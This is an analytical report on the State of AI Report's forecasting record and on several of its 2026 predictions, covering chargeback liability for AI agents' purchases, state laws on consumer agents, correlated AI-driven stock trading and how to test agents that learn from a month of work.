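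The authors accept that timing is a weak defence for a forecaster who promises results within a year. It is also hard to test, because a prediction without a deadline can never be proved wrong. Some predictions also got the direction wrong. The authors expected investment in humanoid robots to trail off after 2024, but it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. They say they underestimated how strongly a compelling story attracts capital. Their third explanation is that they sometimes choose the right trend but the wrong company, as when they expected Apple's research to drive AI that runs on personal devices.

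### How difficult were the 2025 predictions?

A hit rate means little unless we know how likely each prediction was to come true. Someone who predicts ten events that each have a 90% chance should get about nine right, so eight is slightly poor. If each event had only a 10% chance, getting two right would be a good result.

Readers do not always agree with the State of AI Report about which of its predictions were difficult. In 2024 the report predicted that an open-source model would beat OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, on a range of tests. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did so within three months. The report names this prediction as its best by "degree of difficulty", while Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, called it easy as worded.

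Shortly after the 2025 list came out, Mowshowitz published probabilities for all ten predictions from two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, together with his own estimates. He also opened markets on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events, and quoted early prices for five of them. The table gives his first estimates, made before he saw any prices. He simply sided with Sonnet on the emergency debate and broadly agreed with both models on neutrality.

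| Prediction | GPT-5 Pro | Claude Sonnet | Mowshowitz | Early market price | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese lab tops a leaderboard | 74% | 60% | 55% | 34% | Hit |
| AI film wins praise and sparks backlash | 68% | 55% | 80% | – | Partial |
| Agents make a discovery | 36% | 15% | 35% | 60% | Partial |
| Trump's order on state AI laws | 35% | 35% | 25% | 19% | Partial |
| "AI neutrality" becomes a doctrine | 25% | 20% | 20–25% | 29% | Miss |
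| Attack triggers an emergency debate | 25% | 12% | 12% | – | Partial |
| Data centres sway elections | 23% | 18% | 15% | 41% | Partial |
| Major lab returns to open-sourcing | 22% | 25% | 15% | – | Hit |
| Shopping by agents | 18% | 8% | 25% | – | Miss |
| Generated game leads Twitch | 14% | 3% | 5% | – | Miss |

Adding up each forecaster's column gives the number of hits they expected, which is 3.4 for GPT-5 Pro, 2.5 for Sonnet and about 2.9 for Mowshowitz. All three are far below the roughly five hits expected from the report's past record. Two hits is a little below what the outsiders expected, but well within the range of chance. Their forecasts also contradict *The Year AI Went Industrial*, which had called the predictions mostly matters of course.

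Both models distinguished easier predictions from harder ones reasonably well. GPT-5 Pro gave an average probability of 48% to the eventual hits, 37% to the partials and 19% to the misses. Sonnet's averages were 43%, 27% and 10%.

### Scoring the forecasters

The Brier score measures how close a set of probabilities came to what happened. For each prediction, take the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square it. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better:

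Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Sonnet gave the Chinese lab a 60% chance, and the authors recorded a hit, so the penalty is (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. Its 3% for the Twitch prediction, a miss, costs only (0.03 − 0)² = 0.0009. Counting only full hits as having happened, the scores for all ten predictions are:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 0.16 |
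| 20% for every prediction | 0.16 |
| Mowshowitz's first estimates | 0.19 |
| 53% for every prediction | 0.27 |

The flat 20% forecast is hard to beat because it uses the actual hit rate of two in ten, which nobody knew in advance. A forecaster in October 2025 who relied on the authors' record would have given each prediction a 53% chance and scored 0.27, much worse than either model.

The early markets also did worse than the models. On the five predictions with a quoted price, the markets scored 0.22, against 0.09 for GPT-5 Pro and 0.08 for Sonnet. Mowshowitz adjusted several estimates towards these prices, which mostly made his forecasts less accurate. He raised his probability for the scientific discovery prediction from 35% to 50% and lowered it for the Chinese lab prediction from 55% to 40%.

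Ten predictions are too few to rank the two models, and the ranking depends on how a partial is scored. If a partial counts as an outcome of 0.5, GPT-5 Pro scores 0.10 and Sonnet 0.12, which reverses their order. The open-sourcing prediction alone accounts for more than a third of GPT-5 Pro's total penalty and over two fifths of Sonnet's, and its grade as a hit is one of the doubtful ones. Mowshowitz gave it only 15% because he counted at most five labs as major and thought that xAI, Elon Musk's company, was the only realistic candidate. The State of AI Report counted other companies, so part of the apparent forecasting error is a disagreement about what "a major AI lab" means.

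Mowshowitz's reading of the prediction about a Chinese lab favours the report. He noticed at the time that the wording allowed leaderboards other than the two it named and required only a brief lead. A careful reader could therefore have foreseen the lenient grade for Kimi K3 a year earlier.

The earlier lists have no comparable set of probabilities, so nobody can say how much of the 53% came from skill and how much from easy predictions. Readers can vote on the nine new predictions on the scorecard. Those votes could provide a benchmark in 2027 if Air Street publishes them as they stood before the outcomes were known.

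### Did the wording change?

Manifold's market on Trump's order, *SOAI#10*, gives the prediction as "Trump issues an unconstitutional executive order to ban state AI legislation", and Mowshowitz used the same words in his article. The scorecard's version differs substantially because it also requires the Supreme Court to find the order unconstitutional, while the shorter version requires no court ruling.

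Traders priced the shorter version of the prediction. The market stood at 19% in October 2025 and had reached 82% by April 2026, after Trump signed the order. One trader who bought at 81% argued that the order was plainly aimed at banning state laws and that the State of AI Report would probably grade the prediction as fulfilled, but the report graded it as partial. The market's rules say it resolves "to YES or NO" according to the report's grade and do not mention partial grades, so traders could not know what one would pay. Mowshowitz applied the same rule to his other markets, and half of the ten grades were partial.

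The original prediction probably included the Supreme Court. *Summary of Current AI Status in 2025 and Predictions for 2026* (2025), a blog post from three days after the list came out, already mentions a possible Supreme Court ruling. There was also little reason to add the Court later, because it made the prediction harder to fulfil. Shortened versions circulated from the start. Air Street Press (2025) reduced the prediction to "Trump bans state AI laws" in its launch essay.

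The 2023 prediction about buying a chip company is therefore the only clear case of a change in substance. That change is hard to reconcile with the 2023 edition's archive page, where Benaich and colleagues write that keeping partials separate avoids "rounding a nearby event into a complete success".

The promise never to quietly revise verdicts has better support. The scorecard's grades for the 2022 and 2023 lists match those in the decks that first announced them. The 2024 list is less certain. Mowshowitz's October 2025 summary marks five predictions yes and five no, but the scorecard marks two of those noes as partial. Those two predictions concern a foreign state's investment in a US lab and the softening of the European Union's AI Act. The earlier decks mark partials with a tilde, which Mowshowitz may have simplified to a no. The published score of 5/10 is correct either way.

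### Praise for harsh grading

Mowshowitz tied his markets to the authors' verdicts because he trusted them. He called their 5/10 for the 2024 list "tough but fair". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher at Cambridge, said that several of the noes were borderline and that he would not have objected to a score of seven or eight. Mowshowitz agreed that the authors could have got away with claiming seven, though he would have marked them down for it.

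Both men were judging the grades for 2024, which were less generous than those for 2025. Older grades on the State of AI Report scorecard also vary, with some generous and others harsh. The State of AI Report 2022 predicted that NVIDIA would announce a strategic relationship with an organisation working on AGI. NVIDIA invested in several, but the report gave its own prediction only a partial, which is harsh.

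Three of the older hits are hard to defend:

- The authors predicted in 2021 that a small model would match the best result on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with a tenth of the parameters. Google's MaxViT scored 89.53% against 90.88% and had about a fifth of the parameters.
- Another 2021 prediction said that agents using transformers, the design behind most current language models, would surpass human performance in rich game environments. The reason given for the hit is that two systems "make progress in this direction".
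- In 2023 the authors predicted that an AI-generated song would enter one of two named charts. Benaich and Chalmers wrote a year later that this "had already happened last year", before the prediction. Their newer example reached number 27 in Germany, which was not one of the charts. The authors were stricter about gpt-oss, which they ruled out partly for predating the 2025 list.

Regrading these three and the chip-company prediction as partials would lower the strict rate since 2018 from 48% to 42% and the half-credit rate from 57% to 54%.

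## Agents that buy, cancel and trade: three predictions about official rules and findings

Three of the new predictions would each produce a document if they came true: a card network's rule, a state's statute or a market authority's finding. Readers could check the text themselves, which they couldn't do with "major audience praise" in the 2025 list. Arguments over these grades will therefore be about what the text must contain and when it must appear. The prediction about card payments is by far the closest to coming true.

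### How a chargeback works

The State of AI Report 2026 predicts that Visa or Mastercard will introduce "a dispute rule that assigns liability for purchases made by AI agents." The prediction does not cover how much agents will buy, which was the subject of a missed prediction from 2025.

A dispute is the formal procedure that can end in a chargeback, the reversal of a card payment. The cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card. That bank credits the cardholder, chooses the category that fits the complaint and claims the money back through the card network from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant. The merchant can accept the loss or send evidence that the sale was valid, and if the two banks still disagree, the network can decide the case. The category determines what evidence is relevant and which side loses by default.

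Suppose a traveller tells an agent to book a flight to Portland, Maine, and the agent pays $640 for a ticket to Portland, Oregon. The traveller notices three days later, after the 24-hour period in which US airlines generally refund cancelled bookings. The airline sold the ticket that the agent ordered.

The traveller could claim the payment was unauthorised. Who bears the loss then depends on how the agent paid, according to *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, a company that fights chargebacks for merchants. If the agent typed the card number into the airline's ordinary checkout, the airline bears the loss unless it defeats the claim, as in any online card sale. If the agent used a card network's programme for agents, with a verified identity and a token (a substitute for the card number), the issuing bank typically bears the loss from fraud.

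But the traveller did give the agent permission to buy a ticket. Regulation Z, the federal rule on credit cards, defines unauthorised use as use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority. Regulation E, which covers debit cards, has a similar gap. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, illustrates this gap with an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. Because the customer gave the agent access, the purchase may count as authorised, and the customer may lose the protection that applies to stolen cards. Regulators have not settled how either definition applies to AI agents.

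Alternatively, the traveller could admit that the agent acted with permission but claim that the ticket was not as described. In that case, Chargeflow expects the merchant to lose unless it can show that the order matched both its own listing and the customer's instructions. The airline can easily prove that it sold the flight to Oregon that it advertised, but it cannot prove that the traveller asked for Oregon, and it may never have received the instructions. This dispute category exists for merchants who send the wrong goods, but here the airline made no mistake.

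| Basis of the claim | How the agent paid | Who probably bears the $640 |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | Card number in an ordinary checkout | The airline, or the traveller if the bank rejects the claim |
| Unauthorised | A network's agent programme | The issuing bank, or the traveller if the bank rejects the claim |
| Not as described | Either way | Unclear: the airline by default, but it sold what it advertised |
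| A new rule on agents' mistakes | Whatever the rule covers | Whoever the rule names |

No network rule currently makes the company behind an agent liable, but a new rule could. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that an enforcement attorney from New York argued for this at a banking conference in November. The prediction doesn't specify who must pay, so a rule that left the traveller with the whole bill would also fulfil it.

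Even a successful chargeback would return only the $640, and the traveller would still need a ticket to Maine, perhaps at a last-minute price. Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services* (2026), a law firm's guide to travel-booking agents, recommends that contracts state whether reimbursement covers extras such as fare differences, change fees and replacement lodging. A network's dispute rule would probably leave those costs to the contract.

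### The networks' programmes for agents

Card companies have spent years learning to recognise and block bots. The standard check on online payments, 3-D Secure, uses up to 150 pieces of data, such as the customer's location and behaviour on the page. According to FBT Gibbons, an agent fails this check because it connects from a data centre, has no typing rhythm and cannot receive the code that the bank then sends to a phone. Without the check, a merchant usually cannot pass a fraud loss to the issuing bank.

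The networks have responded by giving approved agents their own credentials. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, attaches three signatures to a purchase. One identifies the agent, another links it to a customer and the third protects the payment details. If the agent tries to spend more than the customer allowed, the system rejects the payment and records the attempt. Visa also offers software that connects merchants and agent builders to its systems. In April, Visa (2026) described this software as a pilot with partners including Amazon's cloud business. In a separate programme, banks can work with Visa to test agents' payments using live cards at real merchants.

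Mastercard's equivalent, Agent Pay, issues tokens tied to a registered agent. In September 2026 it added a virtual card that an agent can use without asking before each purchase, within limits the cardholder sets. Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, also describes Verifiable Intent, Mastercard's record of who authorised an agent and what it was allowed to buy. Mastercard told her the record could help resolve disputes. When she asked who would be responsible for a wrong purchase, the company referred her back to the record without naming anyone.

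For the Portland ticket, such a record would prove that the agent made the mistake, but it would not change who pays the $640. Suresh draws the same distinction in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*. She runs the agent business at the payment processor Worldpay, which is pressing the networks on merchants' behalf. She says existing rules handle outright fraud reasonably well when an agent identifies itself properly, but don't clearly cover cases where an agent misunderstands its instructions. Banks tend to side with their cardholders when the evidence is thin, so merchants have reason to want a rule.

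American Express has gone further than its two larger rivals. In April 2026 it promised to protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by a registered agent's mistake. Under that promise the traveller would get the $640 back, although the company did not say whether the airline would have to fund the refund. The prediction does not cover American Express, and the promise came six months before the list. Still, it shows that a card company can promise to cover agents' mistakes without waiting for legislation.

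Banks disagree about whether to give agents any access to customers' money. In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, ruled out giving outside agents unrestricted access to accounts, according to Faridi's *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (2026). A month later, PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the bank was blocking agents whose users had given them a card number. Agents were already paying with cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup.

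On the day of that report, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Users see the merchant, items and amount before approving each purchase with a biometric check such as a face scan, so our traveller would have had a chance to notice the word "Oregon". Chargeflow notes that the wallet's terms leave refunds and chargebacks to others, and that OpenAI limited the launch to adult US subscribers on its Pro plan.

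If people keep final approval over purchases, there will be fewer disputes like the one in Portland and less need for a special rule. Shoppers seem to want that approval. In a survey of American and British fashion shoppers that Sataua cites, only 7% would let an assistant buy without it under conditions set in advance. Worldpay's own research found much more support for agents, with 45% of consumers ready to let one complete a purchase, but the question did not require them to give up final approval.

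Merchants would feel a rise in disputes before most shoppers did. In the US, Visa usually starts monitoring a merchant when its fraud reports and disputes reach 1.5% of its sales and total at least 1,500 in a month. In an invented example from Chargeflow, 0.6% of a shop's ordinary orders end in a dispute. If agents placed a fifth of the orders and 6% of those led to disputes, the overall rate would be 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 0.6% = 1.68%, and the shop could face scrutiny for errors caused by someone else's software.

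### The clause that Visa already has

Visa's rulebook may already contain part of what the prediction requires. According to Chargeflow, the edition of 24 October 2026, dated sixteen days after the predictions came out, has a section on agents. Under rule 4.1.23.10, the cardholder is responsible for any action of a registered agent provider, as if the cardholder had made the payment. For the Portland ticket, this appears to mean that the traveller must pay the $640.

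The same section requires the provider to check the customer's identity and consent, buy only within the criteria that the customer set, and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. If an agent books Oregon instead of Maine, it has violated those criteria and Visa can remove its provider from the programme, but the cardholder remains responsible for the purchase.

A generous grader could call this a rule that assigns liability, but it is not a dispute rule. The clause sets no procedure, and Visa does not explain how a bank should weigh it when a customer complains. *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a newsletter from the web-agent company TinyFish, says that neither network's public dispute guides had a category for agents' purchases, and that the case files had no field for the customer's instructions.

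The other objection is that the clause is older than the prediction. In *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, the lawyers Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026) date Visa's framework for agents to 18 April 2026. By August, TinyFish's newsletter had listed an acknowledgement of cardholder responsibility among Visa's requirements. According to Chargeflow, the October edition of Visa's rules renumbered the section. Benaich's team counted gpt-oss's early date against it and should treat this clause the same way.

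When FBT Gibbons compared the two networks in the spring, Mastercard's public processing rules did not mention agents, and the company was managing them through its product programmes.

A more suitable rule may be coming. PPC Land's *Visa builds payment infrastructure for AI agents to shop on your behalf* reports that Visa is developing dispute, chargeback and fraud rules specifically for agents. Banks had told Visa they feared a flood of calls from customers whose requests an agent had misread. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for card payments, has also set up a task force on agents, but Suresh argues that only the card networks can close the liability gap at scale.

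### Announced or in force

"Introduces" could mean that a network publishes a rule or that the rule takes effect, which can be months apart. In March 2026, Visa (2026) told merchants that a change to payments at petrol stations would take effect on 24 October. An earlier change to disputes over gift cards from bankrupt shops applied to cases that banks processed from 16 October 2021, according to Visa's *Updates and clarifications to dispute rule language*. Most changes come in a spring or autumn release, according to PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release* (2026).

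Both of those autumn dates fall after the State of AI Report's usual publication date. If the rule has to be in force, the spring 2027 release is therefore probably the last one that counts. If publication is enough, a network could fulfil the prediction by announcing the rule in the summer of 2027 for the following autumn.

It is better to treat a rule as introduced when the company publishes the final text with a date on which it will apply, because banks and merchants start changing their systems then. A statement that Visa is working on a rule should not count. The authors are unlikely to be stricter, since they counted even a promise of open weights from Reflection towards a correct prediction.

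The prediction has perhaps an even chance of a full hit. Visa has a motive and a draft framework, and two release cycles fall within the prediction period. But the networks have so far preferred to collect evidence of what customers asked for, and they may want to see more real disputes before deciding who pays. If no new rule appears, the graders could still easily argue for a partial hit based on the cardholder clause.

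### A duty to accept a consumer's agent

The prediction about state law goes further, because such a law would force businesses to deal with agents they might prefer to block. For the prediction to come true, a state has to pass a law "requiring businesses to accept cancellations and claims from consumers' AI agents." A law could meet some parts of that description but not others.

"Passes a law" should mean that a bill has been enacted, normally with a governor's signature. Approval by the legislature is not enough, because the governor can still veto the bill, as Gavin Newsom did in 2024 with California's AI safety bill SB 1047. The law would not have to be in force by October 2027, since the prediction does not require that.

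The law must also cover both cancellations and claims. To cancel a gym membership, an agent only has to identify the customer and say that they want to cancel. To make a claim, it has to request something, such as a refund, a warranty repair or an insurance payment, and somebody has to check whether the customer is entitled to it. A legislature could easily require businesses to accept cancellations from agents but not claims. Finally, the law must oblige businesses to accept the agent's message. A statute that only permitted consumers to use agents, or only recognised agents' actions as legally valid, would not be enough.

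Nearly all US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviews each step. But the act applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, and it does not require a company to let a customer's software use its website. Amazon, for example, sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped on Amazon's site for users.

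California's privacy law comes closer to the predicted duty. Californians can appoint an authorised agent to ask a company to delete their personal data or stop selling it, and the company must respond. The state's regulations define the agent as a person or a business, so software would not qualify by itself, although the firm that runs it might. Consumer Reports, a non-profit, already sends such requests through an app called Permission Slip. For many requests, a company may require signed permission and ask the consumer to confirm it directly.

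The same law also requires companies to obey a signal that a browser can send automatically with each visit to opt the visitor out of the sale of their data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle California's allegations that it had, among other things, ignored these signals. The precedent is useful because the signal has only one meaning, so nobody at Sephora had to judge the request, and a company can obey it at almost no cost. An agent's refund claim for a broken washing machine is far more complicated.

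The closest precedents for the cancellation rule are state laws on subscriptions that renew automatically. California requires companies that accept sign-ups online to let customers cancel online, without steps that obstruct or delay them. A customer's agent could use the same process, but legislators wrote the law with human customers in mind, and a company could still use a test that blocks bots. An amendment of a sentence or two would be enough to forbid such tests for agents with proof of permission. This is the most plausible route to the kind of law predicted, but it would cover only the half of the prediction about cancellations.

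In October 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to set a national standard for human customers by adopting its "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required companies to make leaving a subscription as easy as joining. A federal appeals court struck the rule down on procedural grounds in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect. The FTC had omitted a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits that the law requires for expensive rules. The decision does not prevent states from imposing a similar duty, and the absence of a federal rule gives state legislators a reason to try.

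Supporters of such a law argue that companies use software to answer customers and can make leaving slow enough that many give up, so a customer with an agent would merely restore the balance. One objection is that a company would have to distinguish a real customer's agent from a thief's, a danger Dimon gave as his reason for keeping outside agents out of accounts. Another is that agents could file claims, including weak ones, at almost no cost, and businesses would have to pay for people or other agents to examine them.

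Federal law would limit the reach of any state statute. In 1978 Congress barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services, so our traveller probably could not use a state law to make the airline accept an agent's cancellation. Federal lawyers could also challenge such a state law in court under Trump's order of December 2025. Chargeflow reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September 2026 that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents.

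### The legislative calendar

Most state legislatures meet from January and finish by early summer, so a bill that fails in 2027 will rarely have a second chance before the next report. Early December is too soon to judge the 2027 bills. In California, for example, members cannot introduce bills for the new session until the legislature convenes on 7 December 2026.

| State | Main dates for a bill in 2027 | Effect on the prediction |
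|---|---|---|
| Texas | Early filing from 9 November 2026; session from 12 January to 31 May | A new law would come in time, but the next regular session is in 2029 |
| New York | Session from January to about early June; the governor may sign until the end of the year | A bill could pass in June and remain unsigned in October |
| California | Session from 7 December 2026; final votes around mid-September; about a month for the governor | The last signatures could come just after the report |

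New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a law on the safety of frontier models, in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December. If a bill on consumers' agents followed the same timetable in 2027, it would be signed about two months after the predictions will probably be graded.

California has the best precedents, but a bill there could be even trickier to grade. Its governor often signs important technology bills in late September or the first half of October. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the authors may have to grade the prediction while a finished bill awaits his successor's signature. In that case, a partial would be the right grade.

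The prediction is unlikely to come fully true. It would require a sponsor who wants to regulate both cancellations and claims, a majority that holds despite objections from banks and retailers, and a signature before October. A law in one state on cancellations by agents seems more likely, and should earn the prediction a partial score.

### Why agents might trade alike

The remaining prediction is that a US regulator or exchange will attribute an "abnormal stock move" to "correlated orders from retail AI agents," which are agents that trade for small investors. Correlated orders tend to go in the same direction at the same time. This can happen without a conspiracy. If thousands of people use agents built on a few similar models, and those agents read the same news within seconds, many of them may reach the same decision.

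A small calculation shows why this matters more than the number of agents. Suppose 200,000 agents each have a 5% chance of buying $500 of a little-known share after a news report. On average, 10,000 of them buy, for a total of $5 million. How far a typical day departs from that average depends on how closely the agents' decisions go together, which statisticians measure with a correlation, ρ:

Standard deviation of the number of buyers = √(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

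N is the number of agents and p is the chance that each one buys. Average orders are $5 million whatever the correlation between the agents' decisions, ρ. If the agents decide independently, ρ is zero and the standard deviation is about 97 buyers, or $49,000 of orders. If ρ is 0.01, the standard deviation rises to about 4,360 buyers, or $2.2 million of orders. If all the agents decide identically, either nobody buys or they place $100 million of orders at once.

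Orders of a few million dollars would barely move Apple's share price, but they could move a small company's. The effect would be smaller in practice because customers give their agents different instructions and budgets, the models' answers vary from one run to the next, and professional traders profit by selling when a price suddenly rises. Exchanges also pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves too far too quickly.

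Small investors can already connect software to their brokerage accounts. Interactive Brokers has let customers' programs place orders for many years. In 2025 Alpaca, a US broker that specialises in automated trading, released a connector that lets AI assistants such as Claude trade on instructions in ordinary English. The same year Robinhood, a broker popular with young investors, announced Cortex, a more cautious assistant that explains price moves and helps customers construct trades.

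An agent that watches the market and sends its own orders clearly fits the prediction. If an assistant recommends a share to 100,000 people and each taps a button to buy it, the orders are just as correlated, but they come from people. A regulator would probably describe that as herding on AI advice, and a strict grader should give the prediction no more than partial credit.

US authorities recognised the general danger early. In July 2023 Gary Gensler, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), warned that AI could encourage herding if many traders relied on the same underlying model or data source. In its December 2025 oversight report, FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, raised concerns about brokers' use of AI agents, including agents that act without a person's approval and make decisions that are hard to trace. These warnings do not count because the prediction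 requires a finding about a particular price move.

Such a finding would be hard to make. After the market crash of May 2010, the SEC ordered the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks orders for US shares from the customer's account to the trade. Investigators can use it to see that thousands of small accounts bought within the same minute. It was not designed to record whether a person or an AI agent made each decision, so investigators would have to get that information from brokers and the companies that run the agents. They would then have to show that the agents moved the price, rather than reacted to the same news as everyone else.

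### How long official explanations take

The two best-known investigations of strange price moves took months. One examined the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 1,000 points within the day and recovered most of the loss in minutes. Twelve days later, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published preliminary findings that described possible causes without choosing between them. Their final report, on 30 September, gave a central role to one large investor's program for selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion.

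The GameStop episode is closer to the prediction because small investors drove it. Shares in the struggling video-game retailer rose from under $20 at the start of January 2021 to a peak of $483 on 28 January, as enthusiasts on social media urged one another to buy. The number of accounts trading the stock each day grew from under 10,000 to nearly 900,000. SEC staff released their report on 18 October that year.

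The table applies those delays to the new prediction. For each delay, it shows the latest date a price move could happen and still have an official account in time for the next State of AI Report, assuming the report comes out on 8 October 2027.

| Official account | Delay | Latest date for the price move |
|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, preliminary findings | 12 days | 26 September 2027 |
| Flash crash, final report | 147 days | 14 May 2027 |
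| GameStop, staff report | 263 days | 18 January 2027 |

The preliminary findings are not a useful model because they did not include a cause. A comparable event would so have to happen by mid-May at the latest, or by mid-January if the SEC worked at its GameStop pace. That leaves three to seven months after the prediction's publication. Enforcement cases take even longer. Knight Capital, a trading firm, sent millions of faulty orders into the market on 1 August 2012, and the SEC did not announce the firm's penalty until October 2013.

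Both reports also show that officials are reluctant to blame one group. The GameStop report acknowledged that short sellers, who had bet on a lower price, had to buy shares as the price rose. But it attributed the weeks of high prices to positive sentiment among investors more broadly. The 2010 report on the flash crash did not mention Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London. In 2015, US prosecutors charged him with manipulation that had contributed to the crash.

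An exchange could be quicker. When the New York Stock Exchange failed to hold opening auctions for many shares on 24 January 2023, it traced the fault to a manual error by the next day. But it already had the information it needed about its own systems. To explain a price move caused by customers' agents, it would need information from brokers, and it would have little reason to accuse their customers in public while regulators were still investigating.

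The prediction is most likely to come true through a small, simple case in which a single popular agent makes an obvious mistake. For example, if one broker's customers all used the same agent and it misread a headline about a thinly traded company, the broker's records could establish the cause within weeks. Without such a case by spring 2027, the prediction will probably fail, even if agents are already moving prices.

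## An agent that halves its failure rate in a month of work

The State of AI Report 2026 predicts that an agent will fail half as often on new tasks after a month of working for customers, with no upgrade to its model. To confirm this, somebody would have to design, run and publish a test. Agents have come close to halving their failures on some kinds of work in the laboratory, but the best published studies do not cover a month with real customers.

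### How an agent can learn while its model stays the same

Most agents are not yet capable of continual learning, which *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) describes as improving "through sequential experience". The developer fixes the model's weights after training, and each new session starts with no record of the last. If an online shop's agent wrongly rejects a gift return on Monday and then finds out that gifts have a longer return period, it will make the same mistake on Tuesday unless something carries the lesson over.

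The text that the model reads before it acts can carry the lesson into later tasks. The software around the model, known as the harness, assembles this text, runs the tools and checks the results. The shop's agent could store a note that customers have 60 days, not 30, to return a gift. The harness could search old conversations for a similar refund and show the model how it ended. The agent could also save a reusable skill, such as a short program that finds an order and calculates the refund. Or it could add a line to its own standing instructions that says to check whether an item is a gift before quoting a date.

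Commercial products already do much of this. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes agents that keep notes as ordinary files. Several agents can share the files, and a customer can inspect them or roll them back. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a later feature, called "dreaming", that reviews past sessions on a schedule, looks for recurring mistakes and reorganises the notes.

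### When learning becomes an upgrade

An agent can also learn through its weights if someone trains the model further on the agent's attempts and their outcomes. One method that takes less compute leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. Benaich does not say whether such training would count as a model upgrade.

Updating the agent's weights should not count as a new model version if the training uses only the month's work. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) points out that changing the weights is the classical route to continual learning, and a practical measure of continual learning shouldn't exclude it. A new model version is different because it brings in whatever the developer learned from other data.

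An agent could also appear to improve by using memory built by a stronger model. Tablan and colleagues gave Mistral Large, an open-weight model, a set of simulated requests from bank customers. It completed 6.4% of them without memory and 28.9% when it could read notes that a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, had built up on the same tasks. Mistral's weights never changed, but much of the improvement came from Sonnet 5's experience. A fair test should therefore require the agent to build its memory with the model it started with.

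### What a fair test has to hold fixed

"New tasks" should mean requests the agent has not handled before, within the same kind of work. Remembering the answer to a repeated request is useful, but it would not meet the prediction.

The tasks also have to be equally hard at both dates. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports an experiment with three models, each in three harnesses, on 642 programming tasks. The task accounted for 32% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. If the later tasks were easier, the failure rate could halve without any learning. Drawing both sets of tasks at random from one pool would prevent this.

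A better design is to run two copies of the agent on the same new tasks at the end of the month, one with its accumulated memory and one with none. Asawa and colleagues measure learning this way. The comparison still works if the customer's business changes during the month. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes that users' goals and software interfaces change over weeks or months.

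The model version must stay frozen, which can be hard when new models come out often. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, the head of AI for business at the Japanese company Rakuten has tested Claude models through nearly a dozen launches since September 2024. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Foundry platform now has an optimiser that uses records of an agent's work and experts' comments to propose changes to the agent's instructions, skills and model. A company that accepts a change of model may get a better agent, but it can't use the result as evidence for this prediction.

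Engineers also should not improve the tools during the month, because changes to the harness can raise an agent's success rate even when the model stays the same. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) changed how a harness shortened old tool results and responded to stalled work. When the model's context had little room, the number of programming tasks solved rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. Corrections from customers are allowed because they are part of ordinary work.

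### How many tasks are enough

Suppose an agent fails 80 of 200 tasks at the start and 40 of 200 different tasks a month later. The ratio of the two failure rates is 0.5, exactly the predicted halving. Chance affects both counts, however, and a 95% interval gives the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well:

Interval = ratio × exp(±1.96 × √(1/f₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/f₂ − 1/n₂))

f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of failures at each date, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tasks. The square root is 0.166, so the interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.69. The whole interval is below 1, which shows that the agent improved. But a ratio of 0.69 would mean that the failure rate fell by only 31%, so the test does not show that it halved.

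For the whole interval to fall below 0.5, the agent would have to fail 27 or fewer tasks on the second test, about two thirds fewer than on the first. A larger test of 2,000 tasks at each date, with the same failure rates, would narrow the interval to between 0.45 and 0.55.

Running two copies on the same 200 tasks gives a more precise answer for the same effort. For example, both copies might fail the same 35 tasks, while only the copy without memory fails another 45 and only the copy with memory fails another 5. The failures are again 80 and 40, but the interval is now about 0.39 to 0.64.

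Many companies could run small tests, and some would appear to succeed by luck. If an agent's true failure rate stays at 40% and its owner tests it on 20 tasks at each date, there is about a 6% chance that its failures will appear to fall by at least half. Among 50 companies running that test, about three would see such a result by chance, and those are the companies that would have a result to announce. Scores also vary between runs on the same tasks. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites ten runs of one unchanged programming agent in which scores differed by up to 6 percentage points.

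The State of AI Report's graders will probably accept a measured ratio of 0.5 without asking for a confidence interval. That would be reasonable if the test were large and its design had been fixed in advance.
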